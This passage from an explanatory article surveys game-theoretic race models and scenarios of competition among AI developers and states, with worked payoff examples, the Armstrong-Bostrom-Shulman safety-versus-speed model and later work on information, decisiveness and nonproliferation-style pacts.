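# Race models and scenarios of advanced AI development, and the case for slowing down

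## What race models and scenarios are

Race models and scenarios are two ways to analyse what happens when companies or states compete to build advanced AI first. A race model is a formal game. Its author names the competitors, lists what each may do, assigns a value to every outcome and works out what each competitor would do given the others' choices. A scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future. People cite both to support policies ranging from an international moratorium to a national crash programme, and much of the disagreement is about a few inputs.

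The goal in a race model is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all cognitive work in place of people, or superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Which term is used matters less to the model than whether whoever gets there first gains an advantage that the others cannot overcome.

### Who competes, and why care might cost time

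The best-known competitors are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese competitors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The competition also involves governments. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) identifies the United States and China as the powers whose rivalry is likely to intensify. American officials have begun to describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission advised Congress to set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025)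 cite both examples in *Against racing to AGI*, but doubt that a true race to AGI has begun.

Companies and countries compete at the same time but for different stakes. A company that loses forfeits profits, while a country that loses may, on the more pessimistic accounts, forfeit its independence. A modeller therefore has to choose which competition to model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, treats each country as a single player that steers its own firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit.

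Safety measures such as checks and staged releases take time, so Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this tradeoff with two countries, each of which values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If alignment work (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) slows the growth of capability, both countries cut that work to the bare minimum. This result depends heavily on the assumption that alignment work does slow capability growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a developer who doubles the pace halves the time researchers have to learn from systems at any given level of capability.

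A reasonable argument against slowing AI is that it would slow safety research too, because safety researchers need capable systems to study and may one day need them as co-workers. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer in a hurry might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up losing time. The safety-performance tradeoff, the idea that care slows a competitor down, is plausible, but it is still an assumption.

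In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh, who recount the episode, name one obstacle to pacing: each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Researchers can use race models to state this worry precisely enough to check it.

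### Models, scenarios and role-play exercises

A formal model specifies the players, their options, what they know and how much they value each outcome, then works out which choices are stable given those inputs. Economists began building such models of patent races in the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) places AI race models in the same tradition. The first formal AI race model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, appeared in 2016. AI models typically add a disaster that can strike every competitor at once. Anyone can change a number in such a model and see how the result changes, but factors the modeller left out cannot affect it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose once, have only two options, and hold no elections.

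A scenario is a chain of events that starts from assumptions about technology and politics, with its author judging what happens at each step. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds five scenarios from two variables: whether automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings. In "Plateau", good training data runs short, and at the start of 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares fall, and by 2029 the technology has settled into ordinary use. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and hackers overwhelm small businesses and local governments.

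No calculation determines which of those endings occurs, but the think tank doesn't need one, because it wants to let officials test a policy against several futures. Other authors write scenarios to make a forecast or prompt discussion. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketches four futures that differ in who controls AI (American companies, the American government, China, or an international consortium) and asks technologists, policymakers and scholars to critique them. A scenario can reveal a step that nobody had planned for, but its vividness is not evidence that it is likely.

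A role-play exercise, or wargame, relies mainly on its participants, who take the parts of presidents or company heads. Organisers give them news and decide the effects of their moves. The output is a record of what those participants did under those rules. Pavel and colleagues urged governments to develop wargames with the private sector. Unlike players in a formal model, wargame participants may panic or misread a message. But a wargame has few participants, and a second run may end differently.

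### A worked game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes game theory as the study of situations in which one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do. A small example is enough to follow most of the AI literature.

In a simple race model, two developers each choose to race or to hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are 10 for winning, 1 for losing to the rival, 6 each if both hold back, and 0 for both in a catastrophe. These numbers have no unit; they express how much a developer prefers one outcome to another. A developer that races alone is certain to finish first, and if both race, each wins half the time. Racing can lead to catastrophe, with probability q if one developer races and p if both do.

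A lone racer can therefore expect 10 × (1 − q), and the rival that held back can expect 1 × (1 − q). When both race, each can expect 5.5 × (1 − p), where 5.5 is the average of 10 and 1.

Suppose both developers think the danger is modest, with q at 0.1 and p at 0.3. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3.85 by racing and 0.9 by holding back. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other does, so racing is the best reply in both cases. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers race and get 3.85 each, although they would each get 6 if both held back.

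The outcome in which both race is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Game Theory*, an Encyclopedia.com article, adds the condition that each player's beliefs about the other's choice must be correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats it as an open question whether real people reach such an equilibrium.

Suppose the developers become more afraid, so that q is 0.5 and p is 0.6. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 5 from racing and 6 from holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2.2 from racing and 0.5 from holding back. Each developer therefore does best by copying its rival. There are two equilibria, both racing and both holding back, and both developers prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in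 *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

Finally, if q stays at 0.5 and p rises to 0.95, racing against a racer yields 0.275 and restraint yields 0.5. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does.

| Believed risk | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, p = 0.3 | 9 / 6 | 3.85 / 0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
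| q = 0.5, p = 0.6 | 5 / 6 | 2.2 / 0.5 | Stag hunt |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.95 | 5 / 6 | 0.275 / 0.5 | Restraint always better |

Only the believed risk has changed. The prize and the players are the same throughout.

Racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once q, the risk of catastrophe, passes 0.4. A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, derives the general rule that this threshold equals the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured from the state in which nobody builds. In the worked game, the gain is 4 and the loss is 6, so the threshold is 0.4. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

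The risk must be much higher for restraint to be the best response to a rival who is already racing. With q at 0.5, p has to exceed about 0.91, so the second racer must add a great deal of danger. If it adds none, racing against a racer has 5.5 times the expected payoff of holding back, at any risk short of certainty. The RAND game has only two regions because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Acceleration by one country or both lowers each country's payoff by the same amount, c. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B, and a careful country facing an accelerating one still finishes first with some probability x, below one half. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than c, they face a coordination game. In both regions, a country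 that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large c is.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing is under some conditions the better choice whatever the rival does, because a careful state can still finish first, and then no catastrophe follows. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent risk of losing control. With evenly matched rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and their lower setting for technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once states consider losing control about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. With unequal rivals, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

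Fear can prevent a race only if both developers share it. If one believes the low figures (0.1 and 0.3) and the other the middling ones (0.5 and 0.6), the optimist races regardless, and the worried one, expecting this, does better to race too. Some races also contain no dilemma. For example, if mutual restraint had been worth 5 in the worked game and the risk had been negligible, both developers would have been better off racing, at 5.5 each. Game theorists call this deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a game of this kind in each round. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe collect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe collect 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not ruin them, so the dilemma appears once the chance of ruin passes roughly 13 percent.

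A capability race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on what the racers believe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test that puts such situations to AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Those fixed labels are a reasonable way to sort test questions, but they may not fit a particular race.

### Four assumptions to watch

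The value of winning can also change the result. If it falls from 10 to 6.5 in the low-risk case, racing against a restrained rival yields 5.85, less than the 6 from restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even though the risk is unchanged. People who argue for racing usually value the prize very highly because they expect it to be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The prize is smaller if a runner-up can easily copy the winner.

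The tradeoff between safety and speed is easier to overlook because the worked game covers it in one assumption, that a developer racing alone is certain to win. Suppose instead that it wins only half the time, with the risks still at 0.1 and 0.3. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does. Against a restrained rival, the expected payoff is 6 for restraint and 4.95 for racing, and against a racing rival it is 4.95 for restraint and 3.85 for racing. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma only if a lone racer beats a restrained rival more than about 64 percent of the time.

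The rival's response also matters. In the stag hunt above, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 63 percent. Many arguments for racing in effect set that chance at zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the rival's choice depends partly on one's own, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. But letting players respond to each other doesn't necessarily make a race more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike each make it less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds cumulative shared risks.

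The last question is whether each side can check what the other is doing. In a stag hunt, inspection may be enough, since a player who is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs a penalty, because the low-risk developer gains 3 by cheating on a partner it knows is honest. The penalty must be worth more than 3, or more than 6 if inspectors catch only half the cheats. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

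## The basic model: giving up safety to finish first

The worked game gave each developer two options, racing or holding back, but a developer can also take just slightly less care than its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice of how much care to take. It began as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Later authors keep returning to it, often to dispute its strangest result, that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors know more about who is ahead.

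### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for its talent, ideas and resources. The values of c are random and independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Once the winner has built its AI, the project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect s. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

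The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that abandons every precaution gains one point of score. If µ is 10, the capabilities of two teams differ by 3.3 points on average, so corner-cutting rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, the average gap is 0.17 points, so a weaker team that abandons its precautions can easily beat a stronger team that keeps them.

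### Weighing a better chance against a bigger risk

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams face the same problem. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε. With more teams, there are more rivals to overtake, but overtaking one wins the race only if the rest are behind too. These two effects cancel, so the increase is still ε/µ.

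Winning in a rival's place is worth se, because a win has an expected payoff of s and a win by an equally careful rival has an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The cut therefore brings an expected gain of εse/µ. It also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

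se/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

For two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 1, s is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8.

The teams themselves do badly in this race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a pledge by AI firms to share enormous profits. In its formula, each team's expected payoff is the chance of winning times average safety, plus the chance of losing times average safety times 1 − e. Two hostile teams at s = 0.5 can therefore each expect 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and could expect 0.5. Five hostile teams can each expect 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all took full precautions.

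### What changes when teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A weak team's recklessness can hurt it only if it wins, which is unlikely, so it has little reason to be careful. A strong team will probably win anyway and has more reason to protect the prize. Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. For two hostile teams this is half of c, so a team with a capability of 0.2 takes precautions of 0.1 and a team with 0.9 takes 0.45. The stronger team still has the higher score and wins.

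With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The leader chooses the highest safety level s that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to overtake. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, and its expected payoff could not exceed that level. If it stays second, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore stays second as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. A gap of 0.3 between fully hostile teams (e = 1) leads to a 70 percent risk of disaster, and a tie makes disaster certain.

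The overall risk is the average over all the capabilities that could be drawn at random. With private information, it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above that. With public information, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above e.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
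|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call the added risk from knowing more an information hazard, a term for harm that comes from knowing something true. A team without this knowledge can't conclude that it is weak and has little to lose, or that a rival is close behind.

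This comparison depends on the strange assumption that teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. The assumption becomes harder to defend as developers get better at measuring their own systems.

The comparison between private and public information is more relevant to current policy, and the model does not support a general rule against openness. At full enmity, the two risks are identical until µ passes 1, after which private information is safer. At any lower enmity, public information is safer when µ is small. For two teams with e = 0.5, it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67. The switch happens because private information is dangerous when the winner is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak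 and soon becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close, which becomes rare more slowly.

### What the parameters suggest for policy

A larger µ always lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They concede that µ depends mostly on the technology itself and that people can do little to change it.

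Enmity looks easier to change. Governments and companies can build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. With no information or public information, µ and e enter the formulas only as the ratio µ/e, so halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling µ. With private information, halving enmity helps less than doubling µ. Even as enmity falls towards zero, two teams with µ = 1 still face a risk of one in three, although neither then cares who wins. Each would like to be more careful, but extra care would let a weaker and less careful team win.

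Merging teams lowers the risk in most cases. At µ = 1, going from five hostile teams to two cuts the risk from 0.80 to 0.50 with no information and from 0.83 to 0.67 with public information. With private information, merging can raise the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from five teams to two still lowers it from 0.72 to 0.56, but at µ = 4 it rises slightly, from 0.040 to 0.047, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations.

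Other work supports the general advice to have fewer developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. But neither argument for merging takes into account what a single remaining developer might do with its power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safe win counts as a success whoever wins.

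### Where the model is thin

In the model, the teams choose only once. A team that becomes alarmed halfway through can't slow down, and it can't promise to slow down if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), note that the model therefore leaves out questions of observing a rival and coordinating over time. It also has no regulator to punish a careless winner. Finally, it assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, which poorly describes a race that includes two American companies and a Chinese one.

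Each team's capability is also fixed from the start. A team can't hire more researchers or buy more chips, so it can raise its score only by cutting safety, and every unit of safety lowers its score by one unit. But if some precautions save a developer time, a sensible team would take at least those, however fierce the race.

The model's most important simplification is probably how it values disaster. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might hate each other even more than this, but leave that case aside. The opposite correction matters more for most people, because they would find a global catastrophe far worse than losing a race.

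This correction gives disaster a payoff of −C instead of 0. When no team has any information, the gain from overtaking a rival is still εse/µ, because a disaster is equally bad for a team whoever causes it. The loss from added risk grows to ε(1 + C)/n, so the equilibrium becomes s = µ(1 + C)/(en). With C = 1, two hostile teams at µ = 1 take full precautions, and the risk of disaster falls from one half to zero.

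Roussel and colleagues allow losing control to do more harm than winning does good, and they limit each state to racing or pausing. These two changes add a stag hunt to the outcomes that Armstrong and colleagues found. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The players in that model share the catastrophe, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the rival go first.

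The cost also cancels out of the same comparison in Armstrong and colleagues' game. Teams there hold back because of the extra danger they would create when they would have won anyway. In the worked game, too, fear could deter a second racer only if its racing added to the danger.

### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has two states with the same kind of capabilities and safety choices as before. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and the first state wins with probability

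exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function. The parameter m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and over 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' game.

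Decisiveness is low in research where nobody can be sure that more effort will bring success, and high in projects whose remaining steps are clear, such as improving something that already exists.

Luck makes the largest difference in a dead heat, where Armstrong and colleagues predict no precautions at all. Suppose both states know they are exactly level and one cuts its safety by ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which raises its expected payoff by esmε/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, so the added danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), and if that is more than 1, both states choose full safety. Two hostile states (e = 1) therefore take full precautions at m = 2 and precautions of 0.2 at m = 10, and they take none only when the slightest advantage settles the race.

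Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain why revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If the states turn out to be far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting safety and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they turn out to be close, both cut safety to gain an edge. Secrecy prevents this second effect, but a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may gamble.

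The decisiveness of the race, m, determines which effect prevails. When luck plays a larger part, states in a close public race quickly become more careful, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer improves their chances of winning much. Weak states in a secret race change their behaviour more slowly, and they now win more often. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is higher. At very low decisiveness, both are perfectly safe.

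Even the upper part of that range is weak evidence for secrecy. For the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for unlimited decisiveness give a risk of 0.495 whether information is private or public. Any advantage of secrecy in this example must therefore occur at high but finite decisiveness, and it would be larger with a larger µ.

The older result that a state that doesn't know its own capability is at least as safe as one that does still holds at every level of decisiveness. But the odd behaviour at low enmity disappears once luck plays any part, and states become completely careful as enmity approaches zero.

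Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, since it may run dangerous tests along the way. If safety depends on both states' precautions, each gets only part of the benefit of its own, so both take fewer, much as countries underinvest in cutting emissions. For two hostile states with no information, µ = 1 and unlimited decisiveness, giving winner and loser equal responsibility for safety raises the risk of disaster from 0.50 to 0.75. A state that minds disaster less also takes more risks, which can lead a more cautious rival to cut its own safety to keep up.

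### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how much longer a bomb would take. Funding rose sharply, and in 1945 the United States went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and others had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, since the United States entered the war in December 1941 and its enmity towards Germany rose over the same period.

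They use the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, as their example of a close race in public. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the launch, but he reversed course afterwards, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, their contrasting case, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no race with its rivals followed.

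Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as their example in favour of disclosure, but it fits less well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up.

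But the Americans already thought they were far behind, and in the model a laggard becomes more cautious when it discovers a large gap. They also kept building after they learned that they weren't behind, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Missile counts don't measure safety, so the case doesn't refute the model, but it gives little reason to expect that a visible gap will end a race. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* states a finding that supports the same conclusion.

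### Is transparency dangerous?

In a plain-language summary of their article *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard unless a race is highly decisive. They add that leading AI laboratories regularly published results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. That observation is now dated. Fudenberg and Koh now distinguish the capabilities AI firms have deployed, which are public, from those they have internally, which are often private.

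When developers hide their internal systems, the race is closer to the private-information case, where disclosure can help. Whether it would help depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress or are confident about the remaining steps. If so, disclosure is safest early on and becomes more dangerous as developers come to believe they are close to finishing. Hype could then also do harm by itself, because developers who wrongly believe they are close have more reason to cut corners.

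Roussel and colleagues' model gives broadly similar results. It uses the same logistic curve, with a parameter for technological uncertainty that works like lower decisiveness. In the evenly matched, winner-takes-all race described earlier, doubling that uncertainty roughly halves the harm from losing control at which a mutual pause becomes stable, to about 0.76 times the value of winning. The harm at which pausing is better whatever the rival does falls by about three quarters, to 2.2 times the value of winning.

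In *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good. He worries more about openness regarding source code, scientific insights and possibly capability, which could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information formula, the leader's safety is Δ/e. If the leader publishes its methods, the runner-up catches up, which reduces the lead, Δ, and therefore the leader's safety. Telling a rival the size of the lead doesn't change Δ. An inspector could report a developer's progress without revealing how the developer achieved it.

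Transparency also lets each side respond if the other breaks an agreement to slow down. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues can't capture this benefit, because their competitors choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and transparency matters most when the risk of disaster is neither very low nor very high. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could let rivals see new capabilities sooner. When the risk is low, evaluators would not be enough, because the firms would rather race even if each could see what the other was doing.

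## Models of races over time, and what they say about regulation

Some race models run over many periods, so a state can wait to learn more about a dangerous technology before deploying it, or make a deal with its rival and withdraw if the rival cheats. The results vary more than those of the one-shot models. Depending on the inputs, a close race can be safer than an unequal one, and regulation can help or do nothing.

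### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a technology first. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge. In every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it chooses whether to wait or deploy and, if it deploys, how powerful a version to use. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Below that, the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better, with a smaller risk, δ₁. A state at level 1 doesn't have that option. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues.

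The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity as before, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues keep e below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait, one of them will eventually master the technology, and each has an expected payoff of −e/2. If one deploys the weaker version now, it ends the race with probability w, which includes the small chance δ₁ of a disaster. Deploying therefore raises its expected payoff by we/2 and lowers it by δ₁. Waiting is stable as long as ew is no more than 2δ₁, and in that case neither state deploys before the technology is safe. If w is 0.13 and δ₁ is 0.01, both states wait as long as enmity, e, is below about 0.15.

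Suppose one state has fallen back to level 1, where δ₀ is 0.11. An attempt by this laggard ends in disaster 11 percent of the time and in victory only 2 percent. If it hates losing enough, it will try anyway, because the leader will probably win soon. With enmity at 0.95 and a 1 percent chance of learning something in each period, the risk of disaster in the model is 44 percent while one state lags and 7 percent once it has caught up. With moderate enmity, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race slightly more dangerous.

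Armstrong and colleagues found that a visible tie was the worst case, but in their model a laggard can't win from behind. In this model the laggard always has some chance, so a gap is safe only if the laggard's technology is too poor to be worth trying or the laggard doesn't much mind losing.

Safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has a 21 percent risk of disaster. The states can then settle on never using it, and deploy the weaker version only if they are tied at level 2. If researchers cut the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful version straight away. When one state starts behind, this change raises the overall risk of disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small safety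 improvements until they add up to a large one, or make weaker versions safer so that states choose those instead. This advice applies only while states are not yet using their most powerful versions. After that, any improvement in safety reduces the risk.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in that equilibrium, which makes enmity the safest target for policy. Stafford and colleagues suggest building institutions that create trust, or using rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying, before trying to adjust the gap.

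### Trading knowledge for restraint

In that model, a state's choice depends only on who knows what at the time, so it can't promise to wait on the condition that its rival waits too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) allows such promises. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

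Two states begin with different stocks of AI knowledge. In each period a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Ordinary discoveries bring income in every later period. The two states split the income from knowledge they share, while the leader keeps all the income from knowledge that only it has. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In every period after that, the winner receives a benefit and the loser takes a loss.

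Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a stream of tested technology without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer because only one state is experimenting.

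In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

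High stakes help make the pact possible in this example. If the loser's cost falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to fear from a race.

If ordinary discoveries bring in little, a laggard far enough behind stops racing, with or without a pact. If they bring in a great deal, both sides race whatever the gap. The narrow range of workable gaps appears when their value is between these extremes.

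A laggard that looks ahead won't accept payment to stay out of the race. The leader keeps pulling ahead while it pays, and at some point it can stop paying without provoking a race. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to re-enter the race. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because it gives the weaker party some protection that doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill.

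The pact can also survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried two versions, each with only one side unable to see what the other is doing. In the first, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard still complies if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe, since secret research then isn't worth the expense. In the second, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. That can work too, although a run of bad luck may leave an honest leader with nothing to hand over and so end the deal.

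Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build them within a decade, and won a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. It is hard to say how much the bargain contributed to this, because some countries also received security guarantees, and some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite found that countries given civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

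An AI pact would require more trust than the treaty did. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, whereas an AI laggard would be helping its rival be the first to get a technology that might let the rival dominate it. Nothing in the model limits what the leader does after it wins. The two sides would also have to agree on how far apart they are, but nobody measures AI progress in discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

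### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

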